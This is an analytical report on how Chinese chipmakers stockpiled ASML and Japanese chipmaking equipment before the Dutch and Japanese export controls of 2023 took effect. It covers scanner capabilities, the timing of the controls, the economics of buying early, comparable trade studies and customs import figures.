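# Chinese stockpiling of chipmaking equipment before Dutch and Japanese export controls took effect

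## The machines, the controls and the dates they took effect

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the machines that make advanced computer chips. US companies build many of these machines, but the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the most expensive kind, and Japanese companies compete with American ones for most of the rest. The US government therefore pressed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls, and in March 2023 both announced that they would. The Japanese rules took effect that July and the Dutch rules in September. In the meantime Chinese chipmakers bought record amounts of foreign equipment.

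At least part of this was stockpiling, which means buying equipment earlier, or in larger numbers, than production needs because a government may block a later purchase. Buyers can only stockpile if they know a control is coming and still have time to take delivery. Stockpiling therefore depends heavily on the notice period, the time between the public announcement of a control and the day it can stop a shipment. The Dutch rules formally gave almost six months' notice, but in practice Chinese buyers had longer, and the extra time varied by machine.

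### What the machines do and who makes them

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Each layer goes through roughly the same cycle. A deposition machine adds a thin film of material, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light hits it. A lithography machine, also called a scanner, prints the circuit pattern into the photoresist with light. An etching machine then removes the film wherever the photoresist no longer protects it. A modern logic chip, which processes data rather than storing it, goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Fedasiuk and Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

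Deposition and etching also become harder with each generation of chips. The most precise deposition machines add material less than one layer of molecules at a time, so that the film coats a three-dimensional transistor evenly. The newest transistor designs need etching machines that can cut sideways, underneath a structure, without damaging the material next to it.

Five companies hold an estimated 80–85% of the world market for this equipment, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. ASML makes lithography machines and has about 83% of that segment. Applied Materials, an American company, sells nearly every type of machine except lithography. Lam Research, also American, concentrates on etching, deposition and cleaning. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with both and also makes the machines that coat wafers with photoresist. KLA, another American company,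 makes the instruments that inspect and measure wafers. ASML's only real rivals in lithography are the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, which do much of their business in equipment for older chips.

### Why one scanner can make both old and new chips

Chipmakers name generations of logic chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The number no longer matches any particular dimension of the chip. In the 7-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, the most closely spaced metal wires are 40 nanometres apart, measured from centre to centre. US rules treat logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below as advanced. Older generations are called mature chips and are used in cars, household appliances, industrial machinery and weapons.

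The wavelength of a scanner's light limits how fine a pattern it can print. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML makes them, and they cost $150–400 million each. It has never sold one to China, because the Dutch government has blocked those exports since 2019. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners are older and cheaper. The best of them, immersion DUV scanners, use 193-nanometre light and hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Most of the argument about the Dutch controls is about these immersion scanners. ASML ships about 90% of the world's supply, and Nikon also makes them.

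The chip research firm SemiAnalysis, in *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, worked through what such a machine can do. The starting point is a standard formula in optics:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how much light the lens collects, and is 1.35 for an immersion scanner. The factor k₁ depends on the manufacturing process and cannot fall below 0.25. With 193-nanometre light, the narrowest line that one exposure can print is therefore about 36 nanometres wide, and lines and gaps of that width repeat roughly every 72 nanometres. TSMC's 16-nanometre process already has wires that repeat every 64 nanometres, so a single exposure cannot print the tightest layers of an advanced chip. It can still print mature chips, which have wider spacing.

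Chipmakers get around the limit with multipatterning, printing one layer in several exposures so that the lines of one exposure fall between the lines of another. In a related technique, the factory prints a coarse pattern and then uses deposition and etching to turn each line into two or four. The closest wires in TSMC's 5-nanometre process repeat every 28 nanometres. If later steps multiply the lines by four, the scanner only has to print a pattern that repeats every 112 nanometres, which corresponds to a k₁ of 0.39, well above the physical minimum. In theory, then, a machine that chipmakers buy for mature production can make 5-nanometre chips.

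Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, made and sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without EUV scanners. This is expensive because each extra exposure takes machine time and adds another chance of a defect. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's. A company without access to EUV scanners may well pay the extra cost if its government is willing to cover the difference.

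Multipatterning depends on alignment. If the second exposure lands a few nanometres away from where it should, the lines merge or break. The accuracy with which a scanner places one pattern on top of another is its overlay, and overlay is what mainly separates ASML's newer immersion scanners from its older ones. The regulators built their rules on this difference. The Dutch rule of 2023 covers a DUV scanner of this type if it meets two conditions:

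- it can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller, by the formula above with k₁ set at 0.25;
- its overlay, when the same machine prints both patterns, is 1.50 nanometres or better.

An immersion scanner, at 36 nanometres, meets the 45-nanometre condition. A scanner without the water layer does not, because its numerical aperture is at most 0.93, which gives 52 nanometres. Among immersion scanners, the 1.50-nanometre overlay condition brought ASML's NXT:2000i and every later model under the rule but left out the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The older two can also make 7-nanometre chips, as Tom's Hardware notes in *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*. The overlay condition therefore separated better machines from slightly worse ones, without separating machines for advanced chips from machines for mature chips. It is hard to see what limit could do that for immersion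 scanners.

### What the governments wanted to prevent

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its own citizens. It restricted chips for these reasons, and it restricted the machines too because restricting chips alone would not do much good for long if China could make its own. The Dutch and Japanese governments were more reserved in public, and neither of their rules names China. Both governments spoke of chips with military uses, and Japan's trade ministry, METI (2023), added that it had considered the latest export controls of other countries concerned.

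The US rule targeted factories that make logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, or memory chips past comparable thresholds, as the bureau explained in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). None of the three governments set out to stop China from making mature chips.

All three governments required companies to obtain an export licence before shipping a listed machine. Officials can still approve exports under such a rule, so its effect depends on their decisions. The US bureau announced that it would presume against granting licences for Chinese-owned factories above its thresholds, and would judge foreign-owned factories in China case by case. The Dutch rule, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), does not specify which applications will succeed. It requires exporters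 to name the recipient and the final user of the machine. The minister may attach conditions to a licence and may later withdraw it for reasons of foreign or security policy, a power that became important within four months.

Licensing immersion scanners by end use has an obvious weakness. One company that commented on the US rule doubted that Washington could control equipment once it reached China, since Chinese factories may resell machines or whole production lines. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged the concern in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), and pointed out that such transfers already require US authorisation and that manufacturers usually have their own staff on site. These safeguards offer some protection against a machine moving to another company, but it is much less clear that they help when a factory keeps the machine and changes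 what it makes.

### The calendar

The dates below come from the official texts, apart from the agreement of January 2023, which the three governments never published.

| Control | Announced | Legal text published | Took effect | Notice period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on chipmaking equipment | 7 October 2022 | 13 October 2022 | 7 October 2022 | 0 days |
| US–Dutch–Japanese agreement (press reports) | late January 2023 | none | none | none |
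| Dutch rule | 8 March 2023 | 30 June 2023 | 1 September 2023 | 177 days |
| Japanese rule | 31 March 2023 | 23 May 2023 | 23 July 2023 | 114 days |
| US revision | 17 October 2023 | 25 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | 31 days |
| Dutch extension | 6 September 2024 | 6 September 2024 | 7 September 2024 | 1 day |

The US government's equipment controls took effect on 7 October 2022, the day it released them. Limits on the help that Americans may give to advanced Chinese factories followed on 12 October, and controls on chips and supercomputers on 21 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security skipped the usual round of public comments beforehand because it considered the matter urgent. Chinese factories therefore had no time to stockpile the listed American machines. They could still order comparable equipment from Tokyo Electron or scanners from ASML, but they had reason to suspect that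 this would not last.

The suspicion grew stronger in late January 2023, when the three countries were reported to have reached an agreement in Washington. The terms were not public, but SemiAnalysis understood it to be a verbal deal covering immersion scanners and some other, unnamed equipment. A month later, the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) noted that the Japanese ministry had still not announced anything. Counting from the January reports, the warning before the Dutch rule was about seven months. Counting from the US rule of October 2022, it was 329 days. The table uses a more cautious figure of 177 days.

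On 8 March 2023 the Dutch government told parliament that it was preparing controls on the "most advanced" immersion scanners, without defining the phrase. The same day, ASML wrote in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it took the phrase to mean the NXT:2000i and later models. It added that the controls would take time to become law, and that customers who make mature chips could manage well with less advanced immersion scanners. The gazette text of 30 June confirmed ASML's reading. Chinese buyers therefore had a good idea throughout the notice period of which models they would lose access to and which they could still buy.

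The Dutch government saw the notice as a courtesy to industry. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that companies would have the time they needed to adapt. The gazette printed the rule after 114 of the 177 days, leaving 63.

Besides the scanners, the Dutch list contained only a few types of deposition machine, protective films for EUV masks, and the machines that make those films. Bits&Chips reported in *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* that the deposition items affected a second Dutch company, ASM.

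Japan's list was longer, with 23 items, and had a different emphasis. A Nagasaki University guide to the rules lists eleven items for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The ministry published a draft on 31 March 2023 and took comments until 29 April, according to *Japan to Strengthen Its Export Control Regulations*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The final text appeared on 23 May and took effect two months later, according to *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, CSIS's English translation of the ministry's documents. The rule covers exports to every country, but exporters need an individual licence for each sale to China and can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, as Jiji Press reported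 in *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). The rule applied to about ten Japanese suppliers, including Tokyo Electron, according to Japanese press reports cited by Digitimes.

The US revision of October 2023 went further on lithography than either the Dutch or the Japanese rule. Like the Dutch rule, it covered scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better, but it also covered those with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, which include the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML builds these machines in the Netherlands and had always argued that its scanners contained little American technology. US export law normally covers a foreign-made product only if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of its value. For scanners in the added range, the Bureau of Industry and Security set that share at zero, so any controlled American content brought them under US export law.

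The zero share had two limits. It applied only to scanners destined for the development or production of advanced chips, and it did not apply if the exporting country had put the same machines on its own control list. A year later, the second limit determined which government ASML had to ask for permission.

### What ASML could still ship after 1 September 2023

The Dutch government at first granted licences for China, although the trade press had assumed, when the rule appeared in June 2023, that it would refuse them. ASML could apply before the rule took effect, and on 1 September it told the Chinese business outlet TMTPost (2023) that it had the licences it needed. These allowed it to keep delivering the NXT:2000i and later models to customers in China until the end of the year, and so fulfil the contracts it had signed. It expected to receive practically no such licences from 1 January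 2024.

For these models, exporters therefore needed licences from 1 September 2023, but deliveries continued until 1 January 2024. By the strict definition, the notice period is still 177 days, because from 1 September the government could have blocked any shipment. For buyers, the date deliveries stopped mattered more, and that came 299 days after the announcement on 8 March 2023. The licences gave buyers another 122 days to receive machines, at the end of the period, when orders placed in the spring had had the most time to reach the front of the queue.

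Deliveries ended slightly early for a few customers. On 1 January 2024 ASML disclosed in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. It did not give the date of the withdrawal. These were the newest models on the list and sold for €80–90 million each. *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024), a DutchNews article, cites a Bloomberg report that the government acted under US pressure. ASML said the withdrawal affected a small number of customers in China and expected no material effect on its 2023 results. At that price, the withdrawal can hardly have stopped more than a handful of machines. ASML did not mention the NXT:2000i, which suggests that deliveries of that model continued to the end of December.

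### When the Dutch window closed

Sources give different dates for when China lost the chance to buy because they refer to restrictions on different scanners. DutchNews, following the broadcaster NOS, dates a formal ban to 1 January 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres give September 2024, when the Netherlands extended its controls, and say Chinese firms had two years to stockpile.

| ASML scanner | Licence requirement | Deliveries to China |
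|---|---|---|
| All EUV models | Dutch, since 2019 | None at any time |
| NXT:2000i | Dutch, from 1 September 2023 | Continued under licence to the end of 2023, then practically ceased |
| NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i | Dutch, from 1 September 2023 | As for the NXT:2000i, except that a few customers lost their deliveries shortly before the end of 2023 |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | US, from 17 November 2023, for certain advanced factories only; Dutch, from 7 September 2024 | Continued to most Chinese factories throughout |
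| DUV models without immersion | None under the Dutch rules of 2023 and 2024 | Continued |

The effective cutoff for the NXT:2000i and its successors came in January 2024, when the temporary licences ran out. "Formal ban" is not quite the right description, because the Dutch licence requirement had taken effect four months earlier and no new rule took effect that day.

Dutch controls on the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i took effect in September 2024. The government added scanners with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres to its list on one day's notice, in Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024). The new trade minister, Reinette Klever, gave security as the reason in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). ASML called it a technical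 change and kept its financial forecast the same. The company explained in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) that the exception in the US rule applied now that the Netherlands listed these scanners itself, so ASML would apply for export licences in The Hague instead of Washington.

ASML's description seems more accurate, at least about sales. The Dutch licence requirement is formally wider than the American one because it covers exports to any factory outside the European Union, but requiring more companies to apply does not mean refusing more applications. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which had company data into 2025, found that China's chipmakers could still buy these older immersion scanners unless they were among the specific companies under restriction. In April 2026 Fedasiuk and Torres were themselves still calling for a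 presumption against licences for the whole country, which would make little sense if these sales had ended in September 2024.

The Dutch controls on measurement and inspection equipment took effect on 1 April 2025, as van Gerven reported in *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list* (2025). The September 2024 date given elsewhere is too early.

Unlike the newer models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i had no general cutoff date. Certain advanced factories in China needed a US licence for them from 17 November 2023, thirteen months after the first US rule and with 31 days' warning. Other factories could keep buying them, and an NXT:1980i bought in 2024 to make mature chips can also print 7-nanometre chips.

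## Why advance notice of a control raises purchases

In March 2023, a Chinese chipmaker that expected to need another immersion scanner in 2025 could order it at once or wait. Ordering early meant paying interest on the purchase price, storing the machine, and possibly seeing a better model come out by the time production started. Waiting avoided these drawbacks, but by 2025 the Dutch government might refuse the export licence.

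### When it pays to buy early

A company that simply compares the expected costs should buy early if:

carrying cost < probability of refusal × loss from refusal

The carrying cost is the cost of interest, storage and obsolescence from owning the machine before the company needs it. The loss from refusal is the profit the company would miss by having to use the best substitute instead. This loss excludes the machine's price, since a company that cannot buy the machine keeps its money.

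In a hypothetical case, a chipmaker will need a €50 million machine in two years. Buying it now means a carrying cost of 12% of the price per year, or €12 million over the two years. If the chipmaker waits and the government refuses the export licence, it loses €100 million. Buying now is therefore worthwhile if the probability of refusal is above 12 ÷ 100, or 12%. Buying early can make sense even if the chipmaker thinks the government will probably grant the licence.

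How far ahead a company should buy depends on the same numbers. At a 30% probability of refusal, the expected loss is €30 million, which would cover the cost of holding the machine for five years. In practice, companies would buy less far ahead, because nobody knows exactly what a factory will need in five years. A higher probability of refusal persuades more companies to buy early and gives each one a reason to bring forward more years of purchases, so a few months' notice could in principle raise demand by much more than a few months' worth of machines.

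A company has less reason to buy early if a good substitute will remain available. ASML had said that makers of mature chips could manage well with its older immersion scanners. If this is true, and being refused a newer scanner would cost such a company only €10 million, it should not spend €12 million on buying early even if refusal is certain. On this reasoning, companies that made only mature chips had little reason to stockpile the NXT:2000i unless they expected to lose the older models as well.

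A cheap state loan or a grant can lower the threshold by reducing the carrying cost that the company pays itself. State funding can also lower it because a government may care about the loss to the country's chip supply as well as the company's lost profit, and pay the company to take both into account. The table continues the invented example.

| Invented case | Carrying cost over two years | Loss from refusal | Buy early if the probability of refusal is above |
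|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays all costs itself | €12 million | €100 million | 12% |
| State funding halves the carrying cost | €6 million | €100 million | 6% |
| The state also counts a further €100 million loss to the country | €6 million | €200 million | 3% |
| An older machine is a good substitute, and there is no state funding | €12 million | €10 million | never worthwhile |

With full state funding the company's own carrying cost would be zero, and any risk of refusal would be enough.

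An official announcement raises purchases because it makes refusal more likely while buyers still have time to act. A control imposed without notice also makes refusal more likely, but too late for buyers to respond. Rumours, or a similar rule in another country, can have the same effect as an announcement if buyers believe them. The US rule of October 2022 gave buyers of Dutch and Japanese machines such a warning.

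### Why buyers cannot get all the machines they want

Chipmaking machines take between six months and one year to arrive after they are ordered, according to the technology news outlet TechNode (2023), and the wait can grow when many customers order at once. The next table shows the last day a buyer could have ordered a machine and still received it before each cutoff.

| Cutoff | Last order date with a six-month lead time | Last order date with a one-year lead time |
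|---|---|---|
| Japanese rule, 23 July 2023 | 23 January 2023 | 23 July 2022 |
| Dutch licence requirement, 1 September 2023 | 1 March 2023 | 1 September 2022 |
| End of Dutch deliveries under temporary licences, 1 January 2024 | 1 July 2023 | 1 January 2023 |

Even with a lead time of six months, the Dutch and Japanese announcements came too late for a new order to arrive before the controls took effect. Japan announced its rule on 31 March 2023, more than two months after the last workable order date, and the Dutch announcement of 8 March came a week too late for delivery before 1 September. With the temporary Dutch licences, a scanner ordered between 8 March and 1 July could still arrive by the end of the year if its lead time was only six months. If the lead time was one year, the buyer had to order before January 2023, when the only public warning was the American rule. TechNode reports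 that many Chinese manufacturers did place large orders with Dutch and Japanese suppliers in 2022, probably because they expected a ban.

Even a short notice period can weaken an export control. The control stops shipments, so any machine that leaves before the effective date gets through, whenever the customer ordered it. Suppose the lead time is one year and the government gives six months' notice. The machines that ship during those six months are ones that customers ordered six to twelve months before the announcement. An immediate control would have stopped all of them, so the notice period lets half a year of orders through even if it prompts no new ones.

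Some of those earlier orders will be ordinary purchases for factories under construction, and the rest will be stockpiling by buyers who guessed that a control was coming. Notice therefore raises deliveries by more than the amount stockpiled, and a government that wants to keep machines out of a country should care about both effects.

Production capacity is another limit. A manufacturer can build only a limited number of scanners a year and needs time to expand, so a sudden rise in demand at first mostly lengthens its backlog of undelivered orders. Chinese buyers can then get more machines quickly only if other customers get fewer.

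A manufacturer that expects to lose its Chinese customers in January has a reason to serve them first in December, because a Taiwanese or American customer can still take its machine in the spring. But this delays the customers the manufacturer will depend on after the cutoff, and its own government may object. If the other customers want to postpone deliveries anyway, the manufacturer does not have to choose between them and Chinese buyers, and can give the Chinese buyers their places in the queue.

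Deposits limit how many machines buyers order more than how many they receive. If a machine doesn't arrive before the cutoff, the buyer never has to store or finance it, so its main possible loss is the deposit. When the deposit is small or refundable, ordering makes sense even if the machine is unlikely to arrive in time. A jump in orders is therefore weak evidence that a country has obtained more machines.

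### What buyers did before earlier sanctions and tariffs

Economists have found similar behaviour before other trade restrictions. *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade* (Afesorgbor, 2019) compared threatened and imposed sanctions between 1960 and 2009 using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from characteristics such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. Imposed sanctions reduced trade between the sanctioning country and its target, but threats increased it. The pattern also held for food and medicines, and for different kinds of sanctions. Afesorgbor suggests stockpiling may explain the increase, but the trade figures alone cannot confirm it.

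The closest match to advance notice of an export control is a sanctions threat by the exporting country. Allen (2019), in the University of Kentucky doctoral dissertation *Winning the War*, examined these threats separately, using data on 180 countries from 1950 to 2005. When an exporting country threatened sanctions, its sales to the target rose by 43%. The target also bought about 42% more from its largest suppliers among uninvolved countries, much as Chinese chipmakers could turn to Dutch and Japanese suppliers after the American rule.

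These numbers look less convincing when Allen divides the threats by severity. Only threats of embargoes and blockades have a clear effect on direct trade, and the estimate for threats by exporters implies roughly a fivefold increase in sales, which is hard to believe. Allen classes export restrictions, which would include the Dutch and Japanese controls, as moderate sanctions, and threats of moderate sanctions had no clear effect. The dissertation therefore gives fairly weak support to the idea that such controls cause stockpiling.

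Studies of tariffs can measure timing better, because they use monthly or quarterly data and precise lists of products. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2019) studied a tariff increase that was possible but never happened. Every summer in the 1990s, the US Congress could have ended China's access to normal tariffs, which would have raised the tariff on a typical product by about 31 percentage points. The paper compared US imports from China with US imports from elsewhere, with European imports from China, and with the years after the threat ended. Imports of a typical product peaked in June, at 8% above a reference period some months earlier, and were lowest in January, at 8% below.

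Importers stockpiled even though they thought the tariff increase was unlikely. Alessandria and his coauthors simulated companies' inventories and found that the swings were consistent with importers seeing only about a 3.2% chance of the increase each year. A 3.2% chance of a 31-point increase costs an importer about 1% of the price on average, which might justify shipping goods a few weeks early but certainly not two years early. A chipmaker that could lose access to a machine altogether has much more at stake and should be willing to buy much further ahead.

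Upcoming tariff cuts give buyers the opposite incentive, to wait. Khan and Khederlarian (2018), in *How Does Trade Respond to Anticipated Tariff Changes?*, examined monthly US imports from Mexico between 1990 and 1999. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) removed many tariffs in steps, with a cut every 1 January on a schedule published in the treaty. For each percentage point of an upcoming cut, imports fell 6% in November and December compared with the middle of the year, then rose 12% in the first months after the cut. Imports of goods outside the gradual schedule did not change significantly, and the swings were larger for goods that are easier to store.

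In this case companies delayed purchases until after a known date, while their use of the goods changed much less. This is good evidence that the date affected when they bought, although companies that stockpile buy before the date.

Evidence on individual companies comes from the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 on steel, aluminium and Chinese goods. Carreras-Valle and Lee (2026), in *Tariff Front-Running*, followed 5,776 US companies that import by sea. A company's imports began to rise about four quarters before its first tariff increase, peaked one quarter before it, and then fell sharply. Inventories also rose, so companies were not simply using more. The official investigations began roughly four quarters before the first tariffs, so companies seem to have reacted to the investigations without waiting for a final decision.

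US importers did not stockpile before every tariff. They stockpiled almost no Chinese clothing, footwear or televisions, which the US government taxed in September 2019, apart from a brief rise in March 2018. Imports of another large group of Chinese products surged more than once, including in late 2018, when importers expected the tariff on them to rise from 10% to 25% in January. The government postponed that increase until May 2019. Companies can evidently stockpile for a deadline that is later moved, and they may buy in several waves if the government keeps issuing warnings.

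### Where the comparison with a licensing rule is weak

A tariff raises the price of a product, but a refused licence prevents the buyer from getting it at all, so the loss is usually larger and the reason to buy early stronger. But a tariff applies to everyone on a fixed date, while officials decide on licences one by one. A buyer may expect the government to grant a licence after the rule takes effect, or fear that it will withdraw one it has already granted. The Dutch government did both. Purchases should therefore follow the official date less closely under a licensing rule than under a tariff.

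Scanners also differ from the products in the inventory model of Alessandria and colleagues. In that model, imports start to rise only two to three months before the decision, because companies can get new stock within weeks. A scanner takes too long to deliver to be ordered that late. The three economists note that models of capital goods give similar results, but their own data cover all kinds of product categories. Importers also use up a stockpile of ordinary goods within months, whereas a scanner can work for years if its owner can still get parts and service. The fall in purchases after a control could therefore last much longer.

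The biggest difference may be the seller's willingness to ship. In the tariff studies, exporters willingly ship as much as customers order, but the most natural reading of the results in *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) is that exporters to Russia in 2022 and 2023 were unwilling to do so. The paper uses Russian customs records to compare goods that were about to come under sanctions with other goods. Imports of the threatened goods fell many months before the sanctions took effect, when the stockpiling argument predicts a rise. Imports also fell for products that one country had sanctioned and others had not, even when those other countries never followed. Over the two years, sanctions introduced after April 2022 and the threat of more reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion, and two-thirds of that loss was in trade that was only under threat.

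Part of the early fall came from rerouting, as more of the threatened goods began to arrive through countries friendly to Russia. But the study shows that a warning can reduce trade as well as increase it. Egorov and colleagues do not identify whether buyers or sellers held back. It seems unlikely that Russian companies had suddenly stopped wanting the goods, and a supplier may well avoid a customer whose next shipment could become illegal.

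ASML, by contrast, kept delivering to Chinese customers while its temporary licences lasted. China also did not face the broad, open-ended sanctions that Russia did, so suppliers could treat sales of unlisted machines as ordinary. The tariff studies are therefore probably a better guide to the Chinese case than the Russian case is, even though a tariff differs from a licence.

### What stockpiling should look like in the trade figures

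If Chinese companies stockpiled, deliveries should have risen before the controls took effect. Trade statistics record a machine when it crosses the border, so the rise should lag the warning that caused it by the time between order and delivery. Machines ordered in response to the American rule of October 2022 would have arrived between about April and October 2023. TechNode reported that Chinese imports of Dutch equipment jumped in the third quarter of 2023, but companies building new factories for reasons unrelated to the controls would also have imported more.

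Deliveries should then fall after the effective date, because buyers already have machines they would otherwise have bought later. A fall in deliveries of the restricted models is weak evidence of stockpiling, since a ban would cut those sales to zero anyway. Purchases of equipment that Chinese companies could still buy are a better test. If those purchases also drop while the companies' production does not, the companies are probably using machines from storage. However, fear of further controls can delay the drop, and Chinese companies had new reasons to fear them in October 2023 and September 2024.

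Comparing Chinese imports just before and just after a control would make the control look more effective than it was, because stockpiling raises the first figure and lowers the second. Khan and Khederlarian found a similar distortion in the 2021 version of their NAFTA study, where annual imports exaggerated the response to tariff changes by 56% compared with the actual use of the goods.

Buyers should also shift toward the models they are about to lose. In 2023, NXT:2000i and later scanners should have made up a larger share of the immersion machines that went to China, and the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i a smaller share. This shift would help distinguish stockpiling from a general expansion of Chinese chipmaking, which would raise demand for both groups. But chipmakers everywhere move to newer models over time, so the shift would suggest stockpiling only if it were faster than among ASML's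 other customers, or faster than it had been in China before.

Purchases of unrestricted machines, such as DUV scanners without immersion, should rise less than purchases of restricted ones. Carreras-Valle and Lee found that American companies hardly increased their imports of products that the tariffs did not affect. Some increase would be normal in China, because a factory that installs an extra immersion scanner also needs machines for the layers that scanner does not print, and because buyers could not be sure which machines governments would restrict next. But if purchases of unrestricted machines rose just as much, either China was expanding its factories anyway or its chipmakers feared a much wider ban than the Dutch government had announced.

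## Lithography machines bought from the Netherlands

China imported 176 lithography machines from the Netherlands in 2023, up from 78 in 2022 and 93 in 2021, according to customs data that Hsiao compiled for Digitimes in *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*. Nearly all of them came from ASML. Spending roughly tripled to about $7 billion, and about 90% of the increase came after June.

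### Customs data and company accounts

Chinese customs officials record the value of each imported machine and the country it came from. They use two tariff lines for machines that print circuits on wafers. According to the *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* of Silverado, a Washington think tank, line 8486.20.31 covers step-and-repeat aligners, and line 8486.20.39 covers other machines that project or draw circuit patterns. ASML's expensive scanners evidently fall mostly under the second line. China's imports under that line, from all countries, rose from $2.5 billion in 2022 to $7.1 billion in 2023, even though the number of machines fell from 904 to 794. Imports of step-and-repeat aligners rose only from $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion.

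ASML reports its sales by region and counts a sale when it recognises the revenue, which can be some time after the machine arrives. According to ASML's *Annual Report 2023* (2023), the company normally tests a finished machine in its own factory, the customer signs off the results, and ASML counts the sale on delivery. To deliver machines sooner, ASML also makes "fast shipments", which skip some of the factory tests, and it counts these sales only after the customer has accepted the machine on site. ASML (2022) expected fast shipments to move about €2.2 billion of revenue from 2022 into 2023, and it made them standard practice during 2023.

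Shipments and recognised sales can differ widely. In 2023 ASML recognised revenue on 53 EUV scanners but shipped only 42, according to its *Form 6-K* (2024). None of the EUV scanners went to China, but the same accounting rules apply to DUV scanners.

Customs data are therefore the better guide to when machines arrived. The figures for imports from the Netherlands exclude some used ASML machines, because dealers in other countries also sell to China. Of the 42 lithography machines that China imported in November 2023, 16 came from the Netherlands, 15 from Japan and reportedly 11 from second-hand dealers elsewhere, according to TechNode (2023). The 26 machines from outside the Netherlands cost an average of about $2 million each, so leaving them out makes little difference to the total value.

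Neither source gives the date of the order. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, put ASML's lead time in 2023 at about 18 months, compared with the six months to one year that TechNode gave for chipmaking machines in general. At 18 months, buyers of machines that arrived in late 2023 would have ordered them by the summer of 2022, before the first US rule. TrendForce's *Surge in Chip Manufacturing Equipment Imports from the Netherlands to China* (2023) linked the high imports of November 2023 to the US revision announced that October, but almost no one could have ordered a scanner in October and received it in November. At most, the revision could have changed which existing orders ASML delivered first.

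### Imports month by month

China imported $2.58 billion of Dutch lithography machines between January and July 2023, including $626 million in July, according to Shen (2023), *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged*. Imports in the first half of the year were therefore $1.95 billion, or about $326 million a month. In the next table, the September figure comes from the South China Morning Post's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, and the October and November figures from TrendForce.

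| Period in 2023 | Value of imports | Reported growth on a year earlier | Implied value a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | $1.95 billion | about 30% (calculated) | about $1.5 billion |
| July | $626 million | "nearly eight times" or 1,677% | $80 million or $35 million |
| September | about $1.3 billion | 1,850% | $67 million |
| October | $672.5 million | – | – |
| November | $762.7 million | 1,050% | $66 million |
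| August and December together | $1.5–1.9 billion (estimate) | 343% for August | – |
| Whole year | $6.9–7.2 billion (estimate) | roughly threefold | $2.1–2.6 billion (estimate) |

The full-year estimates start from Hsiao's total for all Dutch chipmaking equipment, which was $2.56 billion in 2022 and $7.24 billion in 2023. The total includes 108 non-lithography machines in 2022 and 68 in 2023. If these cost about as much as the average step-and-repeat aligner that China imported, lithography accounted for $2.1 billion in 2022 and $6.9 billion in 2023. The upper ends of the ranges assume the other machines cost nothing. Subtracting the known months of 2023 from the annual estimate leaves $1.5–1.9 billion for August and December.

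Imports were highest in September, when the Dutch licence requirement took effect. Some of those machines may have left the Netherlands in late August, because customs officials record imports on arrival. ASML's temporary licences then allowed deliveries to continue, and imports in October and November were still more than twice the monthly average for the first half of the year.

The growth rates in the press make the rise look more sudden than it was. At roughly $30 million per machine, China's imports were equivalent to about two machines in each of September and November 2022. When the starting figure is this small, one extra delivery can change the growth rate by hundreds of percentage points. This may be why the two figures for July differ so much. "Nearly eight times" implies imports of about $80 million in July 2022, while a rise of 1,677% implies about $35 million, a difference equal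 to the price of one or two machines.

Longer periods give a more useful comparison. Imports from the Netherlands in the third quarter of 2023 were more than six times as high as a year earlier, though imports in that earlier quarter were weak, according to a Nikkei analysis of customs data summarised by JW Insights, a Chinese consultancy. Over the whole of 2023, the value of imports roughly tripled and the number of machines rose by 126%. That number was 89% higher than in 2021, when China imported more machines than in 2022.

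Some published dollar amounts are also wrong. TechNode put the value of the 16 Dutch machines that arrived in November at $7.627 billion, ten times TrendForce's figure. That would be $477 million per machine, more than the most expensive EUV scanner costs.

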